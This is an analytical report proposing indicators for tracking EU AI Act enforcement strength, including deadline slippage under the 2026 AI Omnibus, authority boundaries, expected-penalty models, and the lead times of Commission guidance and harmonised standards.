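# Indicators for tracking how strongly the EU AI Act is enforced

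## Who enforces the AI Act, and what an indicator of enforcement strength must measure

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages. Under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it binds any provider that places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, including providers based outside the EU. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, which postponed the rules for high-risk systems and partly changed how enforcement is divided between Brussels and the member states.

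Enforcement strength means how likely authorities are to detect, pursue and correct a breach of the Act, and how quickly and severely they do so. No single number measures this, so observers have to infer it from evidence such as dates, budgets, open cases and fines.

### What the Act regulates

The Act has separate rules for AI systems, such as chatbots or programs that sort job applications, and for the models they are built on.

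The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, lists nine practices that the Act bans, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases. Eight of the bans took effect in February 2025. The ninth applies from 2 December 2026 and covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

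High-risk systems remain legal but carry the heaviest duties. A system is high-risk if it has a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as credit scoring, marking exams or sorting CVs. It is also high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs third-party safety checks under the EU laws listed in Annex I. The Omnibus postponed these duties to December 2027 for Annex III systems and August 2028 for Annex I systems.

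Transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's WSGR Data Advisor, providers of chatbots must tell people that they are dealing with AI, providers of image, audio, video or text generators must mark the output so that software can detect it, and businesses that deploy a system to make deepfakes must disclose them.

The Act also covers general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can do many different tasks and be built into many products. Their providers must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most capable models, called systemic-risk models, must also assess and reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

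### Who polices which part

The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes three bodies that share enforcement of the AI Act. The Omnibus sets the exact boundaries between their responsibilities.

| Authority | What it polices |
|---|---|
| AI Office, a part of the European Commission | GPAI models; AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying GPAI model; AI systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine, or are one |
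| National competent authorities | All other AI systems, and most companies that merely use a system |
| European Data Protection Supervisor | AI systems that the EU's own institutions and agencies use or supply |

Three hypothetical cases show how enforcement is divided. If a developer trains a general-purpose model and sells its own chatbot built on it, the AI Office polices both. If a small firm in Lyon licenses the same model and builds a tool that ranks job applicants, the AI Office still polices the model, but French authorities police the tool. If an EU agency then buys the tool for its own hiring, the European Data Protection Supervisor polices that use.

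The AI Office's authority over AI systems has exceptions. Even where one company built both the model and the system, national authorities still supervise AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, along with certain systems provided by police forces, border authorities and financial institutions.

Anyone counting cases needs to know which authority has power over which systems, because a count of zero is uninformative where an authority has no power to act. For example, the Irish regulator cannot open a case against a large developer's own chatbot, but it can ask the AI Office to look into it. The AI Office then has four months to reply that it will act or explain why it won't.

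### The expected cost of a breach

In the standard economic model of enforcement, a would-be offender compares the gain from a breach with the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in their dictionary entry *law, public enforcement of*, trace this model to Jeremy Bentham in 1789 and to Gary Becker, whose 1968 article revived the subject. In Heyes's (1998) version for companies, a firm that maximises expected profit will comply if and only if compliance costs no more than the penalty multiplied by the probability of detection.

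For the AI Act it helps to split the probability in two, since finding a breach and punishing it are different jobs that can fail for different reasons:

*expected cost of a breach = probability of detection × probability of sanction once detected × size of sanction*

A GPAI provider with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion faces a maximum fine of 3%, or €600 million. If the AI Office detected one such breach in ten and sanctioned one in five of those it detected (both rates are invented), the overall chance of that fine would be 2%, and the expected cost of the breach would be €12 million. If compliance would cost the company €30 million, the formula predicts a breach. The overall chance would have to exceed 5% for compliance to cost less.

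A 20% chance of a €60 million fine gives the same expected fine of €12 million. This is the basis for Becker's best-known conclusion, that a state can save money without weakening deterrence by raising the fine and catching fewer offenders. EU authorities can do this only up to the statutory ceiling. According to Polinsky and Shavell, the fine that makes offenders bear the full harm they cause is *h/p*, the harm divided by the probability of detection (in the example, the overall 2%). A breach that does €100 million of harm would then call for a fine of €5 billion, a quarter of the company's turnover, but the Act allows at most €600 million. Once fines approach the ceiling, authorities can strengthen deterrence only by raising the two probabilities, which are also the two factors that outsiders find hardest to see.

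The probabilities may matter more than the severity of the punishment. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, reports a common view among people with judicial experience that changing the probability of punishment affects offending more than changing its severity, though he adds that no prominent theory explains why. *Certainty of Punishment*, a study of environmental compliance, calls the evidence mixed. It is therefore safer to track the factors separately than to rely on their product alone.

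The basic formula leaves out time. A company that discounts at 10% a year values a €12 million expected cost due in five years at about €7.5 million today, and it keeps whatever the breach earns in the meantime. A delay this long is possible because, for the AI systems it supervises, the AI Office may impose a fine up to five years after an infringement ends.

The example also leaves out enforcement errors. Polinsky and Shavell show that wrongful acquittals weaken deterrence by lowering the expected cost of a breach, and that wrongful convictions weaken it by raising the expected cost of compliance. If a compliant company in the example ran a 0.5% risk of the same €600 million fine, compliance would have an expected cost of €3 million, and the deterrent effect would fall from €12 million to €9 million. Such errors are rarer when companies know what the rule requires and regulators apply it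 as published, which is one reason why any measure of enforcement strength should include clear and early guidance.

### What the formula misses

Gray and Shadbegian (2005), writing about pollution control at paper mills, note that most firms seem to comply even though penalties are limited and the incentive to comply looks weak. Researchers outside economics point to social norms and company culture. Within economics, Gray and Shadbegian cite a model by Winston Harrington in which the regulator sorts firms into cooperative and non-cooperative classes, which raises the long-run penalty for cheating well above what any single inspection threatens. The AI Office may already be doing something similar. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, one set of its first formal information requests, on 29 August 2026, went to more than 30 companies that had neither published their training-data summaries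 nor taken part in informal talks with the office.

High compliance under weak enforcement may be less puzzling than it looks. In *Firms' Compliance to Environmental Regulation*, Nyborg and Telle (2006) examined Norwegian data in which inspectors visited firms less than once a year and seldom fined violators, yet serious violations seemed rare. Enforcement against minor violations was lax, and those violations were common. An indicator for the AI Act should therefore not combine a missing training-data summary and a neglected systemic risk in a single compliance rate.

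Duties for GPAI providers began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them or issue fines until a year later. The Commission reports that most of the relevant providers of the most advanced models nonetheless signed the code of practice, a voluntary document that shows how to meet the duties, and discussed their risk work with the AI Office. The Commission is not a neutral source, and the companies knew that its powers were coming. Still, anyone considering only the fines available that year would have predicted no effort to comply.

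Besides fines, a provider risks losing sales and customers. In serious cases the AI Office can require it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the €20 billion company earns a quarter of its turnover in the EU, three months off that market would cost it €1.25 billion in sales, about twice the maximum fine, though the lost profit would be smaller. Reputational damage is harder to estimate. A public finding of non-compliance may drive away customers that have compliance duties of their own, and the formula omits this loss unless "sanction" includes every consequence of being caught.

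*Certainty of Punishment* considers the possibility that explicit financial penalties crowd out a company's own motivation to obey. So the formula is a poor predictor of how many companies will comply. It is more useful for sorting evidence by the part of the threat it bears on, and for showing whether that part is growing or shrinking.

### Four kinds of indicator

| Kind | What it counts | What it reveals about the formula |
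|---|---|---|
| Legal calendar | Dates on which duties and powers apply; dates on which guidance and standards arrive | Whether a sanction is possible at all; how much room there is for mistakes |
| Capacity | Staff, budget, national authorities with legal powers | The upper limit on both probabilities |
| Activity | Information requests, model evaluations, formal proceedings | Probability of detection (requests, evaluations) and of sanction once detected (proceedings) |
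| Result | Fines, corrective orders and binding commitments; code signatures and required publications | Probability and size of sanction; for signatures and publications, how companies respond to the threat |

Most of this scheme has a parallel in ordinary inspection practice. IALI's *Measuring Performance*, a handbook for labour inspectorates, moves from the resources they allocate to the activities they undertake, and then to the outputs and outcomes they measure. The scheme adds the legal calendar because labour inspectors usually enforce rules that have been in force for years, whereas parts of the AI Act do not yet apply and legislators have already moved some of the dates. Until a duty applies, the expected penalty for ignoring it is zero, however many inspectors the authority employs.

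Capacity limits how much an office can enforce but does not determine how much it does enforce. An office with five specialists cannot evaluate many frontier models, and even one with two hundred can choose to open no cases. The Omnibus requires that the AI Office receive "adequate resources" but gives no figure and does not change the budget procedure, so observers must choose their own benchmark for adequacy.

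Enforcement activity is a closer measure of the probabilities, but much of it isn't public. According to WSGR Data Advisor, the AI Office said in an official FAQ that its preferred first tool is "technical compliance dialogues", its informal talks with providers. These talks can uncover and end a breach without leaving a public record. A low count of formal steps could therefore mean either that the office detects few breaches or that it resolves many without publicity.

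Results often mislead, even though they look like the firmest evidence. *Profiting from Pollution*, a study of the US Clean Air Act, begins by observing that the American environmental regulator publicises its large fines, although nobody knows whether even those are large enough to make firms comply. An absence of fines is just as hard to interpret, because it can mean either that everybody complies out of fear of the regulator or that the regulator never looks for violations. Only the other kinds of indicator can distinguish these cases, because a feared regulator will have staff, evaluations and closed investigations.

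### The tests of a good indicator

The OECD, an intergovernmental body that advises on economic policy, reports in *Regulating for effectiveness* that fewer than half of its member countries build benchmarks and performance indicators into rules when they design them. Five tests help identify useful indicators.

An indicator has to be publicly observable. The Omnibus requires the AI Office to publish its decision, with the names of the parties, when it accepts binding commitments, fines a company or closes a case over an AI system under its supervision. Compliance with the four-month deadline for answering a national authority's request would be an excellent measure of speed, but the Omnibus doesn't require those answers to be published. Public visibility also matters for deterrence, because companies act on how likely they believe enforcement is. *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*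 (Polinsky and Shavell, 2005) lists imperfect knowledge of sanctions among the complications for the theory.

An indicator of enforcement strength must record dated events, such as "The Commission opened proceedings against company X on day Y". Dated events can be compared with one another, and the time from one step to the next measures the speed of enforcement. An undated statement such as "The Commission is investigating several providers" doesn't allow either.

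The definition of what is counted must stay the same from one count to the next. Even the number of bans depends on a rule that has to be set beforehand. The Commission counts nine prohibited practices, but the Omnibus inserted intimate images and child abuse material as two separate points, and counting each point gives ten. The share of bans that have led to a case could therefore change only because the denominator did.

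Activity counts most need to be hard to inflate. The OECD's toolkit on regulatory enforcement and inspections warns that judging an inspectorate by its number of inspections or sanctions creates a perverse incentive, because low compliance gives the inspectorate more work to report. The toolkit recommends measuring outcomes such as reduced risk, with improvements in compliance as a proxy. That advice is right in principle but so far hard to follow for the AI Act, because few outcome data exist and the harms at issue with the most advanced models are rare or have not happened. Activity counts are therefore still necessary, but they need some protection against padding. For example, a careful count records more than 30 letters asking for the same missing summary as more than 30 information requests on one subject of inquiry.

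Finally, the indicator should move differently under weak and strong enforcement. This difference can be expressed as a ratio, the probability of an observation if enforcement is weak divided by its probability if enforcement is strong. If a weak regulator had a 99% chance of issuing no fine in its first four months and a strong one had a 96% chance, the ratio would be about 1.03, and the absence of a fine by early December 2026 would be almost no evidence of weak enforcement. If two years without formal proceedings had a probability of 60% under weak enforcement and 15% under strong, the ratio would be 4, and an observer who began at even odds should, after two such years, put the chance of weak enforcement at 80%. All four probabilities are invented, and reasonable people will dispute any real ones. Writing them down before the data arrive still prevents an observer from deciding afterwards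 that whatever happened was a bad sign. The OECD's toolkit also recommends following indicators over several years, partly because results lag behind the work that produces them. Because the enforcement powers date from August 2026, the informative ratios will mostly come from the slower measures.

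## Deadline slippage: measuring postponed and missed dates

Slippage is the number of days between the date the law first set for a duty or deliverable and the date the duty applies or the deliverable arrives. It is the easiest part of enforcement to observe, because the AI Act states when each duty starts and when guidelines and appointments are due from public bodies. But it is easy to misread, because postponed and missed dates have different legal consequences.

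Parliament and the Council can lawfully *postpone* a date by amending the Act. A public body *misses* a date if it has not delivered what it owed by that day, which is a breach.

Companies that ignore a duty after it starts are non-compliant, but this doesn't count as slippage. The ban on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026, as planned, so its slippage is zero. That day, nine of the ten most popular websites in the EU for digitally undressing people were still accessible, according to a German think tank cited in UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*.

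### Calculating slippage

Slippage is the number of calendar days from the original date to the current one. The original date is the one in the 2024 text, even if the law has since changed, so a second postponement adds to the count instead of resetting it. If a deliverable is still missing or exists only as a draft, the count runs to the day of observation.

| Duty or deliverable | Original date | Current date or status | Slippage (days) | Form |
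|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties, Annex III systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 487 | Postponed |
| High-risk duties, Annex I products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 366 | Postponed |
| Machine-readable marking, generative systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 | 122 | Postponed |
| National regulatory sandboxes | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 | 365 | Postponed |
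| Commission guidelines on which systems are high-risk | 2 February 2026 | Draft on 19 May 2026 | At least 106 | Missed |
| Regulators in Austria, Belgium and Croatia | 2 August 2025 | Not appointed by 2 December 2026 | 487 so far | Missed |
| Commission's enforcement powers over GPAI providers | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 0 | On time |

The new dates come from the AI Omnibus. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) gives both the old and new Annex III dates. Tech Jacks Solutions, a vendor's blog, gives the old date for sandboxes, which are supervised programmes where companies test AI systems before selling them. For the missed deadlines, Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives the date of the draft guidelines, and UA.News names the three countries without regulators.

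Parliament and the Council lawfully gave companies 487 more days to prepare for the Annex III duties. By coincidence, three governments have also been in breach of the Act for 487 days. Without its last column, the table would not distinguish the lawful postponement from the breaches.

A deadline can also be both missed and postponed. The 2024 text required the Commission to adopt a binding template by 2 February 2026 for post-market monitoring plans, in which providers explain how they will track a high-risk system once it is in use. That date passed while lawmakers were still negotiating the Omnibus, which then replaced the binding template with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. The deadline slipped by 577 days, but anyone who reads only the amended Act will see a deadline still nine months away.

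### How a lawful postponement can weaken enforcement

Postponing a duty keeps the expected penalty for ignoring it at zero until the new date, and permanently for some systems.

The Act exempts most high-risk systems that reach the market before the duties start, unless their design later changes significantly. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* points out that the cut-off for this exemption moved with the start dates. Suppose a company first sells a CV-sorting tool in March 2027. Under the original timetable, the tool would have had to meet every high-risk duty from its first sale. Under the new one, the company can keep selling it without meeting those duties, even after they start on 2 December 2027. Under the Omnibus, a single unit sold before the cut-off covers all later units of the same type and model. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, 2 August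 2030, so the slippage for the CV-sorting tool has no upper limit.

How long this exemption lasts depends on what authorities treat as a significant change. AI vendors update their products often, so many exemptions may be short. But a vendor could freeze a design to keep its exemption, and the systems that stayed outside the rules longest would then be the oldest.

A postponement also changes what companies expect to happen next. Suppose a company is deciding whether to prepare early for the December 2027 date. Let *q* be its estimate of the chance that the date moves again, *W* what it saves by waiting if the date moves, and *R* the extra cost of waiting if the date holds, including rushed work and any expected fine. Waiting pays when

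*q × W > (1 − q) × R*, that is, when *q > R / (R + W)*

If *W* is €1.5 million and *R* is €1 million (both invented), the threshold is 40%. A company that puts the chance of another postponement at 20% will prepare, and one that puts it at 50% will wait. The Omnibus has probably led many companies to raise their estimate of that chance. Weak enforcement also lowers *R*, which lowers the threshold for waiting. If enough companies wait, their lack of preparation becomes an argument for the next postponement.

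### From conditional dates to fixed dates

The Commission originally proposed tying the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards, guidelines or other support, rather than to fixed dates, in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), published on 19 November 2025. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* explains that, before this support could trigger the duties, the Commission would have had to adopt a decision confirming that it was adequate.

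Annex III duties would have started six months after that decision and Annex I duties twelve months after it. If no decision came, the Annex III duties would have started anyway on 2 December 2027 and the Annex I duties on 2 August 2028.

The Council preferred fixed dates in the negotiating position it adopted on 13 March 2026. Five days later, two European Parliament committees also backed fixed dates, by 101 votes to 9 with 8 abstentions. Both institutions chose the Commission's backstop dates, so the slippage of 487 and 366 days is the longest the original proposal would have allowed.

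They differed more over the marking deadline. The Commission and the Council wanted to give generative systems already on the market six extra months, the committees wanted three, and the final law gives four.

The Digital Omnibus was itself nearly late. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that a first attempt at a deal failed in April. Negotiators reached agreement on 7 May, Parliament adopted the text on 16 June (European Parliament, 2026), and the presidents of the two institutions signed it on 8 July. It entered into force on 27 July, 250 days after the proposal and six days before the Annex III duties were due to start. If it had entered into force a week later, those duties would have briefly applied to companies that had been told to expect a postponement.

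Fixed dates make slippage much easier to measure. Under the conditional scheme, the Commission could have prolonged the delay by not adopting its decision, and no date would have counted as missed until the backstop passed. But fixed dates also prevent the duties from starting early, even if the standards are ready by the spring of 2027.

### The dispute over postponement

The Commission argued that the duties were about to start before companies had the means to meet them. Its consultations had found that standards and guidance were late and that there were delays in appointing national authorities, which it said would raise compliance costs and slow innovation. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, reports the Commission's estimate that the new timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. The largest saving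 in the proposal, €222.75 million, would have come from ending companies' duty to ensure that their staff understand AI, but lawmakers later kept a weaker form of that duty.

Industry groups wanted a delay but disagreed on its form. The telecoms associations Connect Europe and GSMA wanted the high-risk duties to start a year after the standards were in place. SME United, which represents small firms, also wanted to tie the dates to standards and official guidance. CCIA Europe, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, asked for the two fixed dates that lawmakers eventually chose.

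In the Commission's call for evidence, citizens and non-governmental organisations disputed the need to revise the timetable. The consumer organisation BEUC objected to the delay along with several other changes, and the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl called the omnibus "an unprecedented attack on digital rights". But Daniel Schnurr of the think tank CERRE thought the longer timetable was reasonable.

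The procedure was also disputed, because the Commission carried out no separate impact assessment. It argued that the changes were technical and left no policy options worth comparing. This is hard to accept, since the choice between conditional and fixed dates was a policy option, and the Council chose differently from the Commission within four months. The Commission did publish a staff paper on cost savings and what it called the positive impacts of the changes. But without an estimate of the harm that high-risk systems might do during 16 more months without these duties, one cannot conclude from the savings that the delay was worth it.

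Much of the disagreement is about whether the duties would have protected anyone in August 2026. A company can comply without a harmonised standard, but at greater cost and with less certainty that an authority will agree it has complied. Countries without a national authority would have had nobody to check compliance. These are good reasons for some delay, but weaker reasons for the delay that lawmakers chose. Late standards can explain why a hiring tool sold in March 2027 need not comply that year, but they can't explain why it need not comply in 2031.

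### What the day count leaves out

The four postponed dates in the table slipped by an average of 335 days. The average falls to 223 days if two items with no slippage are added, the Commission's GPAI powers and the marking duty for new generative systems. An observer can therefore make the delay look longer or shorter by choosing how many on-time duties to include.

The European Commission began enforcing the GPAI rules on schedule, so the postponement did not affect developers of the most capable models in their role as model developers, though they do benefit from it if they also sell high-risk systems.

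Slippage also cannot capture new duties, because they have no original date. The main examples are the Omnibus's bans on non-consensual intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material, which were not in the Commission's proposal. The Council added them to its position in March 2026, after public outrage over sexualised images of real people that the chatbot Grok had generated on the platform X.

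The bans cover systems built to produce such material, as well as general image generators if the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards against it. A person or business that only uses a system breaks the ban if they use it for that purpose. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) gives the maximum fine for a company as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The percentage for GPAI providers is 3%.

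On the day the bans took effect, the Commission sent requests for information about "nudification" apps to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta. It sent them under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, so they do not count as enforcement of the AI Act.

### A signed record of changes

A better measure records every change to a duty and gives it a sign, with a minus for duties postponed, removed or narrowed and a plus for duties added. It should cover companies' duties separately from those of public bodies, because a late sandbox takes help away from companies and a late high-risk duty takes pressure off them. Applied to the Omnibus's main changes to companies' duties, the record looks like this:

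| Change | Sign | Duties affected | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postponed | − | Annex III duties; Annex I duties; marking for existing generative systems | 3 |
| Removed | − | None outright | 0 |
| Narrowed | − | AI literacy; AI in machinery; definition of a safety component; registration of systems that providers judge not to be high-risk; paperwork for smaller companies | 5 |
| Added | + | Ban on non-consensual intimate imagery; ban on child sexual abuse material | 2 |

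The narrowed duties are the easiest to overlook, because no date changes. Under the AI literacy duty, companies had been required since February 2025 to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. They now have to take measures to support that understanding, but need not guarantee any particular level. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a page on an independent information site (not Niestadt's briefing of the same title), lists 11 changes and wrongly claims that the law rolled back nothing already in force.

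Machinery is harder to classify because the Omnibus took it out of the direct scope of most of the Act's high-risk rules but ordered the Commission to write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. If those requirements apply on time and are as strict as the Act's, the entry should change from "narrowed" to "postponed".

The four rows should stay separate, with the affected duties named, because adding them up treats a ban on one kind of image generator as comparable to the whole set of duties for hiring, credit and exam systems. Whether the total is negative or positive also depends on the unit. Adding up the signs gives 2 − 8 = −6, but counting days of application over the four years from 2 August 2026 gives a net gain of 1,703, since the three postponements together remove 975 days and the two bans add 1,339 each.

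### Warning signs

A single postponement, made when the supporting documents were late, does not rule out strict enforcement later. A second postponement of the same duty would be harder to explain by late documents, since lawmakers set the new dates to leave time for them. In the Omnibus, lawmakers also told the Commission to have the documents ready "in due time", partly to avoid further delays. A second postponement counts as a warning sign once the Official Journal publishes the new date. The marking duty for existing systems can no longer trigger this sign, because its grace period ended on 2 December 2026.

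An earlier sign is a "stop the clock" proposal, a short amendment intended mainly to move a date and proposed in the six months before that date. The six-month window opens on 2 June 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 February 2028 for Annex I products. The Omnibus took 250 days to become law, so a proposal made this late would have to pass much faster. By then, diligent companies would have spent most of their compliance budgets, and a delay would reward those that had waited. The Omnibus would not have met this definition, because the Commission proposed it 256 days before the Annex III date. A similarly early proposal in 2027 would count as a warning only if it became law, because it would then be a second postponement.

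Any new exemption for systems already on the market, such as a later cut-off or the loss of the 2030 deadline for public authorities, is also a warning sign, even if every start date holds. The Commission's guidelines are also worth checking, because a very narrow reading of "significant change" could exempt as many systems as an amendment would, without a vote in Parliament.

Missed dates can give warning before any of these signs appears, since lawmakers justified the 2026 postponement by pointing to standards and national authorities that were already late. The Commission's next deadlines under the Omnibus are in 2027: guidelines on applying the Act alongside product-safety law by 1 August, legal acts specifying where product law already gives equal protection by 2 August, and guidance on monitoring plans by 2 September. According to *AI trilogue deal to ban AI nudifier tools*, a press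 release from the Greens/EFA political group in Parliament, the Commission was "very unhappy" with the new deadlines for guidelines and machinery rules. If it misses the 2027 deadlines, companies will have the same argument for delay that succeeded in 2026, with about three months left before the Annex III duties begin.

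## Guidance, standards and codes delivered on time

Slippage measures how late a document arrived against its legal deadline, not how long companies had between reading the explanation of a rule and having to obey it. Many of the AI Act's duties are hard to apply without such an explanation. For example, the ban on intimate imagery depends partly on whether a provider has "reasonable technical safeguards". The explanations come from Commission guidelines, voluntary codes of practice, and technical standards written by CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies.

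### Why late guidance weakens enforcement

Commission guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority, but the guidelines are very influential in practice. Mondaq's *Article 50 EU AI Act* (2026) predicts that national authorities will follow the transparency guidelines closely, and warns that a business that departs from them without good reason takes a real regulatory risk.

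Until guidelines exist, a company can adopt whichever plausible reading of a duty costs least to follow and, if an authority objects, argue that the law was unclear. The duty still applies and the authority can still bring a case, but it has to defend its own reading in court, and authorities in other member states may have settled on a different one. A cautious authority will probably wait for the guidelines before bringing a case.

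Uncertainty about a rule lowers the probability of a sanction once an authority has detected a breach. If it made the authority drop half of its cases, the expected cost of a breach for the €20 billion company in the earlier example would fall from €12 million to €6 million, with no change in the fine or the number of inspectors.

Harmonised standards have a stronger legal effect. A company that follows a standard cited in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to comply, and public authorities then have to prove otherwise, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. This presumption gives companies and authorities a shared benchmark when the standard is good, but it also protects companies that follow a lax one.

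### Lead time and the on-time share

Lead time is the number of days between the final publication of a document and the date the rule it explains applies:

*lead time = date the rule applies − date of final publication*

The lead time is negative if the final document comes out after the rule starts to apply. For a standard, the final date is the day it is cited in the Official Journal, because the presumption of conformity starts only then. A draft's date gives an upper limit on the lead time, since the final text cannot come before the draft.

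The second measure is the on-time share, the number of documents finished by their legal due date divided by the number whose due date has passed. It leaves out documents with no legal due date.

| Document | Due in law | Draft | Final | Lead time, original date of rule | Lead time, current date of rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines on prohibited practices | None | – | 4 February 2025 | −2 | −2 |
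| GPAI code of practice | 2 May 2025 | Third draft, March 2025 | 10 July 2025 | 23 | 23 |
| GPAI guidelines | None | – | 18 July 2025 | 15 | 15 |
| Serious-incident guidance, high-risk systems | 2 August 2025 | 26 September 2025 | None confirmed | At most 310 | At most 797 |
| High-risk classification guidelines | 2 February 2026 | 19 May 2026 | None confirmed | At most 75 | At most 562 |
| Code on AI-generated content | None | – | June 2026 | 33 to 62 | 33 to 62 |
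| Transparency guidelines | None | 8 May 2026 | 20 July 2026 | 13 | 13 |
| Template for fundamental rights impact assessments | None | November 2026 | Pending | −167 at best | 320 at best |
| Guidelines on the intimate-imagery ban | None | 2 December 2026 | Pending | −38 at best | −38 at best |
| First harmonised standard (quality management) | April 2025, then August 2025 | 30 October 2025 | 14 October 2026 | −73 | 414 |

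The European Commission gives the date of the draft incident guidance, and its website dates the code on AI-generated content to June 2026. National Law Review's *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text* (2026) gives the date of the draft transparency guidelines, and Mayer Brown gives the date of the final ones. Law-firm summaries need checking against the Commission's pages. Mayer Brown's summary, for example, dates the GPAI guidelines to July 2026, a year too late.

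Where lawmakers changed the date a duty starts, the last two columns use the dates for Annex III systems. The duty to report serious incidents binds only providers of high-risk systems, so the table counts it from the day the high-risk rules start. For the code on AI-generated content, the range covers every possible day in June. The transparency rows use the August 2026 date, although generative systems already on the market had until December to mark their output.

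The 2024 text set deadlines for four of the Commission's guidance documents, and none arrived on time, so the on-time share is zero. The GPAI code was 69 days late, the incident guidance at least 55 and the classification guidelines at least 106. The template for monitoring plans, which the Omnibus later replaced, never came. Four documents are too few to support a trend, and the share does not distinguish between late documents and those that never came.

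Lead times are a little more encouraging. The median is 15 days for the five final documents that explain rules whose main dates never moved, so the Commission has usually finished explaining a rule shortly before it applied. That leaves enough time to read a guideline but rarely enough to redesign a product around it.

The Commission's original Omnibus proposal suggests a benchmark for high-risk systems, since it left six months between adequate support becoming available and the start of the Annex III duties. None of the five documents came six months before the duties it covers. A chatbot notice may need less time, because it is far simpler to add than a risk-management system.

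Draft guidance also helps companies prepare. The draft transparency guidelines came out 86 days before the duties applied, and they already stated that calling a chatbot an "assistant" would not tell users that they were dealing with AI. Companies could start work then, but they risked having to redo some of it.

The two measures can give conflicting results. If the Commission delivers its guidance on monitoring plans on the due date, 2 September 2027, the on-time share will rise, but companies will have only 91 days to use it.

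### Two drafts from late 2026

The Commission published draft guidelines on the intimate-imagery ban on 2 December 2026, the day the ban took effect. The Brussels Times reports that comments are open until 8 January 2027, so the final text will come at least 38 days late. The Commission adopted the transparency guidelines 47 days after consultation ended. At the same pace, the guidelines on the ban would be final on 24 February 2027, a lead time of −84 days.

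How much guidance matters depends on the kind of system. The operator of an app advertised for undressing people needs no guideline to know that it is illegal. General image generators are harder to judge because their legality can depend on the provider's safeguards. According to Mondaq's *Council Of The EU Gives AI Omnibus Final Green Light*, the safeguards must be reasonable both for preventing such images and for correcting reported misuse.

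Suppose a provider's filter stops 95% of attempts to digitally undress a real person. On 2 December, neither the provider nor its supervising authority could know whether that was reasonable. Large, general-purpose providers therefore have the best excuse, and the AI Office itself polices some of them. People can also enforce the ban directly in court, so a judge may have to decide what is reasonable before the Commission has finished its guidelines.

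The Commission had little time to write guidelines on the ban, since the Omnibus entered into force only 128 days before the ban applied. But negotiators had agreed on the ban in May, and the Commission could build on its guidelines on the older bans. Publishing a draft in September would have let companies comment before the ban applied.

The second draft, by contrast, looks early. Under Article 27 of the Act, certain organisations must assess how an Annex III system could affect people's fundamental rights before they start using it. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission published a draft template for these assessments in November 2026, more than a year before the duty applies on 2 December 2027. An explanatory notice sets out who must do an assessment and when. Feedback is open until 15 January 2027, and organisations had until 4 December 2026 to volunteer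 to test the template.

The template matters for enforcement as well as convenience. Once it is final, organisations must use it and notify the market surveillance authority of the results. Every bank or public body that files an assessment will then answer the same questions, which should make it easier for authorities to spot missing or careless assessments.

But the template is early only because the duty was postponed from its original date of 2 August 2026. The preprint *Proposing PaFRIA*, which designs its own assessment process, notes that the AI Office had to develop a template and that none existed. If the original date had held, organisations would have done their first assessments without one. Recording only the current date would make the Commission appear 320 days early, although most of that time came from Parliament and the Council postponing the duty.

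### From request to citation

Standards take much longer than guidelines, because outside experts have to agree on the text and the Commission then has to accept it. The table shows the progress of two standards, one finished and one under way.

| Stage | What happens | Quality management (EN 18286) | Risk management (prEN 18228) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for standards | May 2023 | May 2023 |
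| Drafting | Experts in a joint committee, JTC 21, write the text | Before October 2025 | Finished December 2025 |
| Public enquiry | National standards bodies collect comments and vote | 30 October 2025 | May 2026 |
| Adoption | CEN and CENELEC approve the final text, if necessary after a second, formal vote | 12 July 2026 | Pending in October 2026 |
| Assessment | The Commission checks the text against the Act | July to October 2026 | Pending |
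| Citation | The Official Journal publishes the reference | 14 October 2026 | Pending |

Most of these dates are public. The Commission's register lists requests, standards catalogues list enquiries and adoptions, and the Official Journal lists citations. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, records when the quality-management standard was adopted and cited, and Longterm Wiki records when its enquiry began. The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025) states that national standards bodies run the public consultations.

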